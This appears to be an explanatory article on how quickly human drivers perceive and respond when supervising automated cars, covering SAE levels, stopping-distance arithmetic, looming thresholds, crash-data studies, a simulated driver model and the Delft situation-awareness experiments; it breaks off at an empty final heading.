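# Human perception and response time limits in supervising automated driving

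## What a supervising driver has to do, and how much road it takes

Supervising automated driving means watching over a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, or standing ready to step in when the car meets something it cannot handle. Many automated cars depend on a human supervisor, who may sit in the driver's seat or at a screen in a remote office. How well supervisors can do the job depends on how long they need to understand a traffic scene and how long they then need to respond with the wheel or pedal. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied both limits at length in ordinary cars. Automation changes the conditions because the supervisor may have had very little to do for a long time before having to act.

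### What each level asks of the person

The usual scale for automated cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard the engineers' association wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The scale runs from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in what the person still has to do.

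At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of the events on a road. The driver therefore has to watch for all of them, judge whether the system suits the conditions, and take over at once when it does not, with no guarantee of a warning. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language guide from the US road safety agency, summarises the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

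A Level 3 car does all the driving and monitoring within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and checks whether it is about to leave those conditions. The person may look away, but has to take over when the car asks. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to the car's request but need not monitor for it, just as people can hear a fire alarm without watching it. The user should also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre or broken suspension, even if the car gives no signal. After asking, the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds". SAE's standard gives no more exact figure, whereas UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such cars, uses ten seconds.

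At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may be asleep. If something fails, or the car reaches the edge of the area or conditions it can handle, it brings itself to safety, for example by stopping in its lane or pulling off the road. It can still alert the passenger that the motorway is about to end and somebody should drive the remaining miles, but safety does not depend on a response. A minimum risk manoeuvre is a stop or other safe ending that the car carries out by itself when nobody takes over. Some Level 3 cars can perform one in some circumstances, but the standard requires the car to manage without the person only at Level 4 and above.

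From here on, "driver assistance" means Level 2, "conditional automation" means Level 3 and "driverless operation" means Level 4. SAE International instead calls Level 2 "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the car controls either steering or speed but not both. It also applies "supervise" only to drivers who must watch continuously, which excludes Level 3 users. Here the word covers them too because, like Level 2 drivers, they must take over when something goes wrong.

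A level describes the job that the manufacturer has given the person, so someone reading messages behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still responsible for driving. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. The standard does not allow intermediate levels. One of its drafters told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE International's magazine, that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", a label that would make it unclear whether the person may look away.

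Canellas and Haga (2020), who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, argued in *Unsafe At Any Level* that SAE's scale of automation levels is itself part of the problem. They compared the Level 2 driver to someone working with a partner who alone has seen the instructions. The partner may become unable to finish at any moment, without notice, and the person who never saw the instructions is then blamed for the failure. They said the levels specify who does what but not how the driver and the system are supposed to work together. The driver is left with whatever engineers could not automate, and nobody has checked that a person can do all of those tasks together. SAE International can fairly reply that its standard classifies systems and imposes no requirements on their design. But the objection holds against anyone who takes a Level 2 label as evidence that a driver can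 carry out the Level 2 role.

### From hazard to avoidance

*Driver Reaction Time*, by the human-factors specialist Marc Green, describes what has to happen before a car slows down for a pedestrian who steps into the road. The driver sees a shape and, drawing on memory, recognises it as a person. The driver combines that with the car's speed and distance and realises that the two are going to meet. The driver then chooses whether to brake or steer, and the brain prepares the movement. To brake, the driver has to lift a foot from the accelerator, move it sideways and press the brake pedal. The brakes take a moment to engage, and then friction slows the car.

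Each of these steps has its own reasons for running late. Poor light and low contrast delay the first one, as does an object at the edge of vision. Surprise slows recognition, and so does uncertainty about where or when something will appear. Choosing takes longer when there is more to choose between. In the classic laboratory arrangement, where each of N possible signals calls for its own response, reaction time follows the formula

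RT = a + b log₂ N

where *a* is the shortest time the situation allows and *b* is a constant. Every doubling of the number of possibilities adds the same amount of time. A road is not a laboratory, but a driver who has to weigh braking against swerving into a lane that may or may not be empty faces the same kind of delay. As for the movement, an emergency speeds up large motions such as stamping on a pedal and spoils fine ones. Turning a wheel is quicker than moving a foot across to the brake, provided the hands are already on the wheel. In an automated car they may not be.

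The understanding a driver needs before choosing is called situation awareness, and the standard account is by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* gives her definition, which has three parts: perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". Endsley numbers these as levels 1 to 3, but calling them perception, comprehension and projection avoids confusion with the unrelated levels of automation.

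In driving, perception covers obstacles and one's own speed. Comprehension is knowing whether another road user is a danger, and projection is knowing what that road user will probably do next. An inexperienced driver may see everything an experienced driver sees without understanding which of it matters, according to *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*. Checking where a driver's eyes are pointing therefore tests a condition for perception but reveals little about comprehension or projection.

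Green uses "situation awareness" more narrowly than Endsley, for the step between recognising an object and choosing a response. Endsley's definition covers everything up to that choice, and it suits supervision better because a driver can do much of the work in advance. A driver who has been following the traffic already knows roughly who is in the next lane and how fast they are going, so when the car ahead brakes, only the braking is new. A driver who has been reading has to work all of this out after the alarm sounds, while the car keeps moving.

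### How much road it takes

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. Before the brakes come on, the car covers

distance before braking = *v* × *t*

where *v* is its speed and *t* the response time, meaning the time from the moment the hazard becomes visible, or the alarm sounds, until the driver applies the brakes. Once they are on, it covers

braking distance = *v*² / 2*a*

where *a* is now the deceleration. The second formula follows from the fact that a car slowing at a steady rate takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed on the way.

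At 120 km/h a car moves 33.3 metres every second. With hard braking at 8 m/s² it needs 4.2 seconds to stop, and covers about 69 metres in that time. The response time supplies the rest:

| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 50 m | 69 m | 119 m |
| 2.7 s | 90 m | 69 m | 159 m |
| 7 s | 233 m | 69 m | 303 m |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Accident investigators often assume 1.5 seconds for a driver in an ordinary car, which Green criticises because no single value fits all cases. The 2.7 seconds is close to an average of published takeover times cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Seven seconds is a common warning time in research on distracted drivers, so the last row represents a driver who uses all of it before touching the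 brake.

A slightly slower response can turn a near miss into a high-speed crash. If a stationary lorry is 119 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops just short of it, but one who brakes after 2.7 seconds has 29 metres left when braking starts and hits it at about 91 km/h.

Halving the speed to 60 km/h halves the distance travelled before braking and cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 17 metres. The driver's response therefore accounts for an even larger share of the total distance at lower speeds.

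The totals in the table assume that the driver brakes very firmly, so they are close to the shortest distances a driver could need. Green warns against assuming maximum braking, because people do not always press the pedal all the way or in one continuous movement. His worked example, on a dry and level road, implies a deceleration of about 7.4 m/s². He also allows about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage, which adds as much as 10 metres at 120 km/h, or about 5 if the brakes work at half strength during that time. Road designers assume much gentler braking. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, design guidance from the Texas transport department, uses 3.4 m/s², a rate that about 90 per cent of drivers exceed and that still lets them steer on a wet surface. At that rate, the braking distance from 120 km/h grows from 69 metres to about 163, and the total with a 1.5-second response grows to about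 213.

### The clock in a takeover

Suppose the car is in conditional automation, travelling at 120 km/h towards a broken-down lorry stopped in its lane. The car sounds an alarm when the lorry is 233 metres away. The driver looks up from a phone, sees the lorry and presses the brake 2.7 seconds after the alarm.

The alarm is the takeover request, the car's signal to the person to resume driving. The takeover time, from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking, is 2.7 seconds. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard, or the limit of what it can handle, if it carried on as before. Here it is 7 seconds. Time to collision is the time until impact if nothing changes speed or direction. It is also 7 seconds when the alarm sounds, but unlike the time budget it keeps falling, to 4.3 seconds when the driver brakes.

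Time budget and time to collision start out equal in this example only because the limit is a stationary object. If the car issues a takeover request because the motorway is ending, there is a time budget but no time to collision. If the vehicle ahead is moving, time to collision depends on how fast the gap is closing. A car travelling at 120 km/h, 50 metres behind one travelling at 90 km/h, has a time to collision of 6 seconds.

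With a budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h, the driver must start braking hard within 4.9 seconds of the request to prevent the crash, because braking takes 69 metres, which the car would otherwise have covered in 2.1 seconds. The driver in the example stops with 74 metres to spare. In *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, Tanshi and Söffker (2024) include the time for the manoeuvre in the budget, because takeover time shows only when a driver has regained control, not whether he or she has finished avoiding the danger. Liang and colleagues likewise define the budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. The car may slow down while it waits, which gives the driver more time. The driver can also steer round the lorry instead of stopping, but must first check that the next lane is clear.

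Published takeover times are hard to compare because researchers end the measurement at different events, so the same takeover could yield a short time or a long one. An ISO standard ends the takeover time at the start of manual driving, and Liang and colleagues found two readings of that phrase. Some researchers use the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands back on the wheel or a button press. Others use the first conscious input to the controls, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way down. Green's *Takeover Time* lists other endpoints, including the moment the eyes return to the road and the completion of a lane change. The definition used here, first deliberate steering or braking, follows the second reading, and any figure based on a different definition needs a label.

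The point from which response time is measured also varies. A driver who sees a pedestrian step off the kerb can tell at a glance what the danger is and where. A takeover request is usually a tone or a vibration, an arbitrary signal that something is wrong, so the driver still has to find the hazard. In driver assistance there may be no request at all. Takeover time is then measured from the critical event, such as the car ahead starting to brake, and an investigator has to decide when the driver could first see it.

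## How quickly an attentive driver reacts when the car ahead brakes

In the most studied emergency in manual driving, the car ahead brakes and the driver behind has to brake too. An attentive driver is watching the road, has a foot on the pedals and already knows how the traffic is moving. The supervisor of an automated car may have none of these advantages, so an attentive driver's response time is close to the best a supervisor could achieve.

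### One number for each kind of event

In a much-cited review from 2000, Green gave three typical response times for braking in daylight and good visibility. A driver who expects to brake needs about 0.7 seconds, including 0.2 to move the foot. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, such as a car crossing from the side. Part of the extra time in a surprise comes from drivers hesitating because they expect the other car or pedestrian to stop. An earlier review by Paul Olson, which the British research laboratory TRL quotes, reported that 85 to 95 per cent of drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds in a straightforward situation, and that the minimum is about 0.75 seconds.

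The traffic psychologist Heikki Summala objected in the same year that response time also depends on urgency, citing evidence that drivers can respond to a highly unexpected event in a second or less if the danger is close enough. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) supports him with a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap, or how many seconds behind the other car the driver was following, explained 88 per cent of the variation between experiments.

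Green has since disowned the way people used his figures. In his introduction to a web version of the article, he compares it to a monster he let loose. He adds that a slow response does little to explain a crash. An investigator still has to find out why the driver responded too late.

### How drivers see that a gap is closing

Urgency matters partly because of what the eye can detect. Drivers have no direct reading of the distance or speed of the car ahead. They see an image that gets wider as the gap closes, and looming is the rate at which it does so. An object of width *W* at distance *d* fills an angle, in radians, of about

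θ = *W* / *d*

as long as it is much farther away than it is wide. If the gap is closing at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about

looming = *Wv* / *d*²

At a steady closing speed, halving the distance makes the image of the car ahead grow four times as fast. So a distant car hardly seems to change size at first, then grows quickly in the last few seconds.

People cannot detect very slow growth. In the experiments for *Scaling of relative velocity between vehicles* (1996), subjects could judge how fast they were closing on another vehicle only when its image grew by more than about 0.003 radians per second, or roughly a sixth of a degree. Setting looming equal to a threshold *q* gives the distance at which a driver can first see the gap closing, and dividing that distance by *v* gives the time to collision at that moment:

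time to collision at detection = √(*W* / (*v* × *q*))

The table below shows the results for a stationary car 1.8 metres wide. The last column uses a much higher threshold, which some researchers consider more realistic for drivers who are not expecting trouble.

| Closing speed | Threshold 0.003 rad/s | Threshold 0.02 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7.7 s, at 77 m | 3.0 s, at 30 m |
| 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) | 4.2 s, at 141 m | 1.6 s, at 55 m |

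At higher speeds, a driver has less time to react after detecting the closing gap, and the car takes longer to stop. At 120 km/h, hard braking takes 69 metres. A driver who detects the closing gap to a stationary car at 141 metres has 2.2 seconds to start braking hard, but one who detects it at 55 metres cannot stop in time. These figures assume the driver relies only on looming, the apparent growth of the car ahead. Hazard lights or a visible queue may let the driver know sooner that the car is stationary.

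When two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front brakes, looming starts from zero. Suppose both are travelling at 120 km/h and the front car slows at 5 m/s². Looming passes 0.003 radians per second after about 0.4 seconds if the time gap is one second, and after about 1.3 seconds if the gap is two seconds. The driver who is farther back responds later partly because, at first, only the brake lights show that the car ahead is slowing.

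The right threshold for real roads is uncertain. Green argues that laboratory values need a "field factor" because research subjects have advantages that ordinary drivers lack, and that very few such factors are well documented. The higher figure in the table comes from work on unexpected hazards, which put the threshold as high as 0.02 or 0.03 radians per second.

### What drivers did in real emergencies

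*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) examined recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Most came from a project that put instruments in the cars of 3,147 American drivers, and the rest from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. The videos showed where each driver was looking and how wide the vehicle ahead appeared.

As a measure of urgency, they divided looming by the angle. The width cancels out, leaving *v*/*d*, which is one divided by the time to collision. A value of 0.2 per second corresponds to a collision about five seconds away, and drivers' behaviour changed at this value. In 142 of the events they could analyse, the driver looked back at the road after urgency had passed 0.2. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was looking ahead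 as urgency passed 0.2. Of these drivers, 80 braked within the following second, 20 had braked earlier and 22 took longer.

Brake lights explained much less. In 59 per cent of events they were already on throughout the driver's last look at the road, so the response could not have been triggered by the lights coming on. When they came on during that look, the driver usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later. Markkula and colleagues conclude that response time measured from when the brake lights come on mainly reflects how quickly the situation becomes dangerous. Drivers responded fairly fast once the situation was dangerous.

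A sample of crashes and near-crashes leaves out drivers who braked early enough to avoid trouble, which could make late braking look typical. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may have skewed their results but doubt that it produced the pattern. The bias could explain why few drivers braked before 0.2, but not why so many braked just after it. They also used the timing pattern from the road to predict average response times in four simulator experiments, whose data were not selected for crashes, and the predictions accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. The simulator check is the stronger response to the concern about bias, although it rests on only four averages.

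One proposed explanation for drivers' response times is evidence accumulation, an idea from laboratory research on decisions. In this account, the brain adds up noisy evidence over time, and the driver acts when the total reaches a threshold. Strong looming, the rapid growth of the lead car's image as the gap closes, brings the total to the threshold quickly. Weak looming adds little, so random fluctuations matter more and response times vary widely. Brake lights also count as evidence that the car ahead is braking, while a turn signal counts as evidence against it, since the car may be about to leave the lane. Some of the slowest drivers in the recordings were following a vehicle that signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane. Expectation, which Green stressed in 2000, and urgency, which Summala stressed, therefore both affect the same process.

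### Starting the clock at the first surprise

Drivers sometimes expect looming. A driver closing in on a car that is slowing to turn off sees strong looming but has no reason to brake hard unless the car stops halfway through the turn. Engström and colleagues, who work at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, therefore propose that drivers accumulate surprise, meaning evidence that conflicts with what they expected. Drivers approaching a red light expect the car ahead to brake, so it makes little sense to time their response from its brake lights.

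In their simplest version, people watch a video of the event and mark when the first surprising evidence appeared. A second mark shows when the evidence had become conclusive, which for a braking car means looming of 0.05 radians per second. The interval between the marks is the ramp-up time. Using 36 American crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking ahead and showed no sign of impairment, they obtained

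response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

so each additional second of build-up adds about half a second to the response. The correlation in those events was 0.55, which means that ramp-up time accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between drivers. The formula did better on the averages from the four simulator experiments that Markkula's team had used:

| Time gap | Deceleration of vehicle ahead | Ramp-up time | Average response | Formula |
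|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The 2000 review would predict a response time of 1.25 seconds for all these drivers, since each faced a braking vehicle, but only the top row comes close. In that experiment, the vehicle ahead was already much slower than the participant's car when it braked, so the danger grew almost immediately. The formula predicts a response 0.8 seconds too fast for the bottom row, which comes from an experiment with only eight participants. Three of the four ramp-up times are longer than any in the 36 events the formula is based on. The formula is a rough guide to how response time changes with the situation, but a poor way to work out how quickly a particular driver should have responded.

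Marking videos by hand is slow and partly subjective. Engström and colleagues also sketched an automatic method. Software trained on driving data predicts where another vehicle will probably be one second later, and surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the vehicle's actual position, so an unlikely position produces a large value. They demonstrated the method on a single simulated cut-in and left proper testing for later.

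### A simulated driver, step by step

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driver that also decides what to do. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. The model gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, which is low if the plan will probably lead to situations that drivers like, such as staying in lane at the desired speed, or will provide useful information. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and each plan covers the next six seconds.

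1. The simulated driver sees only the angle that the other vehicle fills and how fast it is growing, and has to infer distance and speed from them. The inference becomes less certain with distance. Growth below 0.00215 radians per second goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines 75 possible futures for the other vehicle, mostly ones in which it obeys traffic norms such as staying in lane or giving way. If the vehicle breaks a norm, the driver stops relying on that norm and takes more of the physically possible paths seriously.
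3. At each step, the program works out how far the current plan falls short of the best possible outcome. It multiplies this shortfall by a constant and adds the result to a running total of surprise. As long as the total stays below 1, the driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step.
4. When the total reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. The program generates 100 candidates, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them and goes through ten such rounds. It penalises collisions and leaving the road heavily, and also marks a plan down for leaving the lane, losing speed, harsh braking or steering, and following too closely. The limited search represents how little a person can think through in the time available.
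5. Moving from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. In another run, at 25 m/s with a one-second gap, perception took only about 0.2 seconds, and the driver steered as well as braked.

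The looming threshold is lower than the usual 0.003, although Schumann and colleagues and Markkula and colleagues cite the same 1999 experiment for their figures. With the lower value, a driver approaching the stationary car at 120 km/h would detect the looming 5.0 seconds before impact instead of 4.2.

### How closely the simulation matched people

Schumann and colleagues first ran 896 simulations of a driver responding to a braking lead car. Response times rose with the time gap, much as in the meta-analysis that Engström's team cited, but stayed at about one second for gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The simulated driver braked harder when the danger was more urgent, and crashed only at the 0.5-second gap, which is shorter than any in the human data.

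The next test used a University of Leeds simulator experiment in which an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane at one of three angles. When the car crossed steeply, most people escaped towards the opposite lane. When it crossed only slightly, they typically moved towards the shoulder. At the middle angle it headed straight for them, and most crashed. The simulated driver showed the same pattern and crashed in 82 per cent of runs at the middle angle. This fell to 52 per cent when it could evaluate ten times as many plans.

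The drivers in Leeds took between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds to respond, counting from the start of the swerve, far longer than Green's 1.5 seconds for a surprise. This was probably because they could not tell whether the oncoming car would keep crossing or turn back, so steering to either side was risky. The simulated driver's median times were close to theirs, but it did not reproduce how steering times changed with the angle. When the oncoming car swerved at a small angle, the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

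The third test used a simulator experiment from Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. In one version the car pulled out from a standstill, and in the other it never stopped. Each version had 26 first encounters. Both people and the simulated driver usually avoided the car that pulled out from a standstill but often hit the one that never stopped. Their median response times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds.

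The Guelph result deserves the most weight because the researchers did not adjust the model's parameters for that test. They had taken 12 of the 26 main parameters from earlier work and adjusted 13 by hand until the output resembled human behaviour in the first two tests, so a good match in those tests shows only that the model can reproduce the data. However, they chose which traffic norms to program for each test, so the simulated driver in the Guelph test already expected a turning car to give way. Results are also sensitive to the size of the collision penalty and to the constant that sets how fast surprise builds up.

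Schumann and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the build-up of surprise made the simulated driver respond much faster than people in all three tests. Removing the looming threshold made it brake too early when the car ahead was far away. Removing the assumption that others follow the rules let it avoid nearly every crash at the Guelph intersection, but made it unrealistically cautious in normal traffic. That assumption delays people's reactions in an emergency, but they need it for ordinary driving. Removing the reward for seeking information changed almost nothing, so these tests lend little support to that part of the theory.

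### What the simulation leaves out

The model simulates a driver responding to one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver. Its looming threshold applies only to objects straight ahead, and it has no equivalent threshold for a pedestrian stepping in from the side. It also omits darkness, fog and glare, and the difference between looking directly at something and noticing it at the edge of vision. Every run uses the same parameters, so response times vary less than they do among real people. The model also leaves out distraction, which may explain why about a tenth of the Guelph participants showed no visible reaction before hitting the car that had not stopped.

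The simulated driver is always watching the road and already controlling the car when the emergency begins. For supervised automation, the main omission is that this driver never has to look up from a phone, work out what the traffic is doing or put its hands back on the wheel.

Four of the seven people who wrote the 2026 paper worked at Waymo, which also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology and has a commercial interest in the answer. Liu, Engström and Markkula, in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, describe response timing as crucial for comparing automated cars with human drivers. Engström's 2022 formula was meant to provide a benchmark for this by estimating how soon a sober, attentive person would have responded in the same situation. If the modelled person is too slow, the automated car looks better than it should. Outsiders can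 check some of this work because Schumann and colleagues released their code for non-commercial research. Another reason to give the Guelph experiment more weight is that it has no authors in common with their paper, while the Leeds experiment has two. UN Regulation 157 also contains a benchmark modelled on human performance, so the choice of model can affect both what regulators accept and what a company says about its own cars.

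## How long it takes to understand a traffic scene: the Delft video experiment

Knowledge of an unfamiliar traffic scene builds up over several seconds. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how much people had taken in after watching a scene for 1 to 20 seconds. They mainly tested perception, the first of the three parts of situation awareness. They also tested projection to a small extent, since anyone who knows the positions and speeds of other cars can estimate where they will be next.

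### What the participants saw and did

At Delft University of Technology, 34 people aged 20 to 31, all with driving licences, watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's point of view. Their own car stayed in the middle lane at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) with four or six other cars around it, some visible only in the three mirrors. No car changed lane or speed. After two practice clips, each person watched 24 more in random order, four at each of six lengths (1, 3, 7, 9, 12 and 20 seconds).

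When a clip ended, the participant recreated its last moment by placing between one and eight cars on a top-down view of the road. They also marked each car as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. There was no time limit. The computer then showed the correct layout next to the participant's attempt.

Some traffic layouts are harder to remember than others, so Lu and colleagues divided the participants into two groups and showed both the same traffic. The clips ended at the same moment, but one group's started earlier. A difference between the groups on the same scene therefore came mainly from the extra viewing time.

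### How the researchers scored the answers

The simplest score was the difference between the number of cars placed and the number really there. To score positions, a program had to decide which placed car stood for which real one. It tried every possible pairing, added up the distances between partners and kept the smallest total:

distance error = min Σ √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Here *x* is a car's position across the road and *y* its position along it, with 1 for the placed car and 2 for the real one. Six placed cars and six real ones allow 720 pairings. If the participant forgot a car, the program paired the missing car with a placed car that already had a partner, so the omission added to the error.

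The program then compared speeds within the same pairs. The penalty was one point for judging a slower car to be equally fast and two points for judging it to be faster. For the last score, the program joined the outermost cars in the participant's layout into a polygon and compared its shape with that of the real layout. It ignored size because people tend to underestimate distances on a screen.

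Choosing the smallest total can pair a car with the wrong neighbour. The experiment began as a master's thesis, *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic* (Coster, 2015). Coster checked an earlier version of the program by asking nine people which cars they had meant. The program's pairings matched their answers completely in 23 of 29 scenes.

### What people knew after 1 to 20 seconds

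Participants knew which lanes the cars were in after about 3 seconds, and longer clips brought no further improvement. Their accuracy about the number of cars and the overall shape of the layout levelled off at about 7 seconds, and their accuracy about the cars' positions at about 12. Judgements of relative speed improved little between 3 and 9 seconds, but were still getting better between 12 and 20. The group that saw the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 scenes.

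Coster's thesis gives the results in more familiar units and uses slightly different scoring. A placed car counted as a match only if it was within 38 metres of a real one, measured along the road, and each missed car counted as an error of 38 metres.

| | Four cars, 1 s | Four cars, 20 s | Six cars, 1 s | Six cars, 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in number of cars | 14% | 1% | 19% | 6% |
| Real cars matched | 80% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
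| Average position error | 21.2 m | 15.9 m | 19.9 m | 14.4 m |

Even after 20 seconds, then, the average car was some 15 metres out of place. Scores that had levelled off were not necessarily accurate.

The 7-second figure is also somewhat uncertain. Lu and colleagues made 15 comparisons between clip lengths for each score and set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings. The improvement in car counting from 7-second to 20-second clips was about half as large as its variation between participants, and it fell just short of the threshold. Beyond about 7 seconds, further gains were therefore hard to detect in a sample of this size, but people may have kept learning more slowly.

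Speed takes longer because people have to infer it from changes in the scene. In these clips the changes were small, since the other cars were at most 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) faster or slower than the participant's. At the looming threshold of 0.003 radians per second from the previous section, a driver closing at 2.5 m/s on a car 1.8 metres wide would see its image growing only within about 39 metres, or 27 metres at half that closing speed. Many of the cars were farther away, so participants had to compare positions over time. A difference of 1.25 m/s changes a gap by only 9 metres in 7 seconds, but by 25 metres in 20. For their next experiment the Delft team chose differences of 20 km/h, which they considered representative of real roads. Differences that large should be visible sooner, so the 20-second result probably does not apply to a car catching up with a slow lorry.

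### The order in which people build the picture

The eye tracker recorded usable data from 21 participants. Between 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. After about 7 seconds, they looked mostly at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often. Lu and colleagues infer that people first find out where all the cars are and then follow individual cars to judge their speed. The late improvement in speed scores fits this account, but the eye-tracking data did not show which car a person was looking at, so there is no direct evidence for the second stage.

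The researchers chose four and six cars partly because the psychologists Pylyshyn and Storm had found in 1988 that people can track up to five moving objects. Participants made more mistakes with six cars than with four, but this does not establish a limit of five on the road, because the experiment compared only two amounts of traffic and participants had to look back and forth between the windscreen and the mirrors. The limit may also matter less if drivers concentrate on the most hazardous cars. In a 1997 experiment by Gugerty, whose method the Delft team adapted, when there were many cars to remember, people remembered the most hazardous ones best.

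Participants who felt they had enough time did not score significantly better than those who felt rushed, so drivers' sense of being ready may be a poor guide to what they know. Eye movements may not be a much better guide. In the 2017 data, neither mirror glances nor time spent looking at the road correlated significantly with the scores, although *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes monitoring awareness as it builds by counting how many times per second the eyes settle on something.

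### From the screen to the road

Several features of the experiment probably made understanding look quicker than it would be in a car. The participants came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have above-average spatial skills. They knew that a test was coming, and each clip began with five seconds of looking at a target on the screen. Nobody was drowsy, had to stop reading first, or had to steer while taking in the scene. Lu and colleagues accept that their time estimates may therefore be too low.

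Other features could have made the task harder than driving. A single monitor gives a narrow view without some of the usual depth cues. The clips had general motorway noise unrelated to the cars shown, so participants could not hear a car approaching alongside. They also had to turn a driver's view into a map and hold it in memory while they moved the cars into place with sliders. Gugerty had found that people forget some cars' positions while reporting others. The scoring also counted a car far behind as much as one directly ahead, though a driver can often ignore the car behind.

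The net effect of these influences is unknown. The experiment is better evidence for the order in which people take in a traffic scene, with lanes first and speeds last, than for the exact number of seconds a carmaker should allow.

### Looking for hidden hazards

Researchers can use a driving simulator to test understanding without asking people to recall the scene. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, recorded whether drivers looked towards latent hazards, places where a danger could emerge but has not yet. A parked van that might hide a pedestrian is a typical example. Drivers have little reason to check the far side of the van unless they understand what could be behind it, so a glance there is evidence of understanding as well as perception.

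While the simulated car drove itself, participants worked on a task inside it for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. Then, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard, a tone signalled them to take over. A comparison group drove manually throughout and detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the group with 4 seconds of warning. The shortest tested warning that let drivers do as well as the manual group was 8 seconds. The researchers tested no times between 6 and 8 seconds, so the real minimum could lie anywhere in that range.

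Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in the Netherlands with 50 participants, who played a game on a tablet while the simulator drove. Those with 4 seconds of warning looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent. Tan and Zhang (2022) suggest in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness* that drivers may need more than 8 seconds for some of these hazards because they involved moving road users.

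Tan and Zhang studied a less urgent task, leaving a motorway at a planned exit. In an online experiment, 30 people played a game on their phones until a voice asked them to take over, between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit. When they felt ready, they pressed the space bar to stop the video, then answered 12 questions about two cars ahead, their own speed and their turn signal. Some questions tested perception, such as whether the car ahead was signalling. Others tested whether participants understood what its driver intended or what they needed to do in response.

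Correct answers rose from 64 per cent with a 6-second warning to 84 per cent with 16 seconds, and longer warnings brought no clear improvement. Tan and Zhang conclude that awareness levels off with a warning of 16 to 30 seconds. They think this is longer than Delft's 7 to 12 seconds because their task was harder, since people had to stop playing, understand more kinds of information and decide when to take over.

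Part of the difference, though, comes from what the two experiments measured. The Delft figures are viewing times, whereas participants in the exit experiment could go on playing after the warning. They took over after 11 seconds on average with a 16-second warning, and after 27 seconds with a 60-second warning. Each warning time also had its own road scene. Tan and Zhang's shorter report of the same experiment, *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, lists this as a limitation. Participants did worse with 8 seconds than with 6, which suggests that some scenes were harder. The experiment supports giving an early warning before an exit, but it does not isolate how long people need to understand the traffic.

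### Deciding without knowing the whole scene

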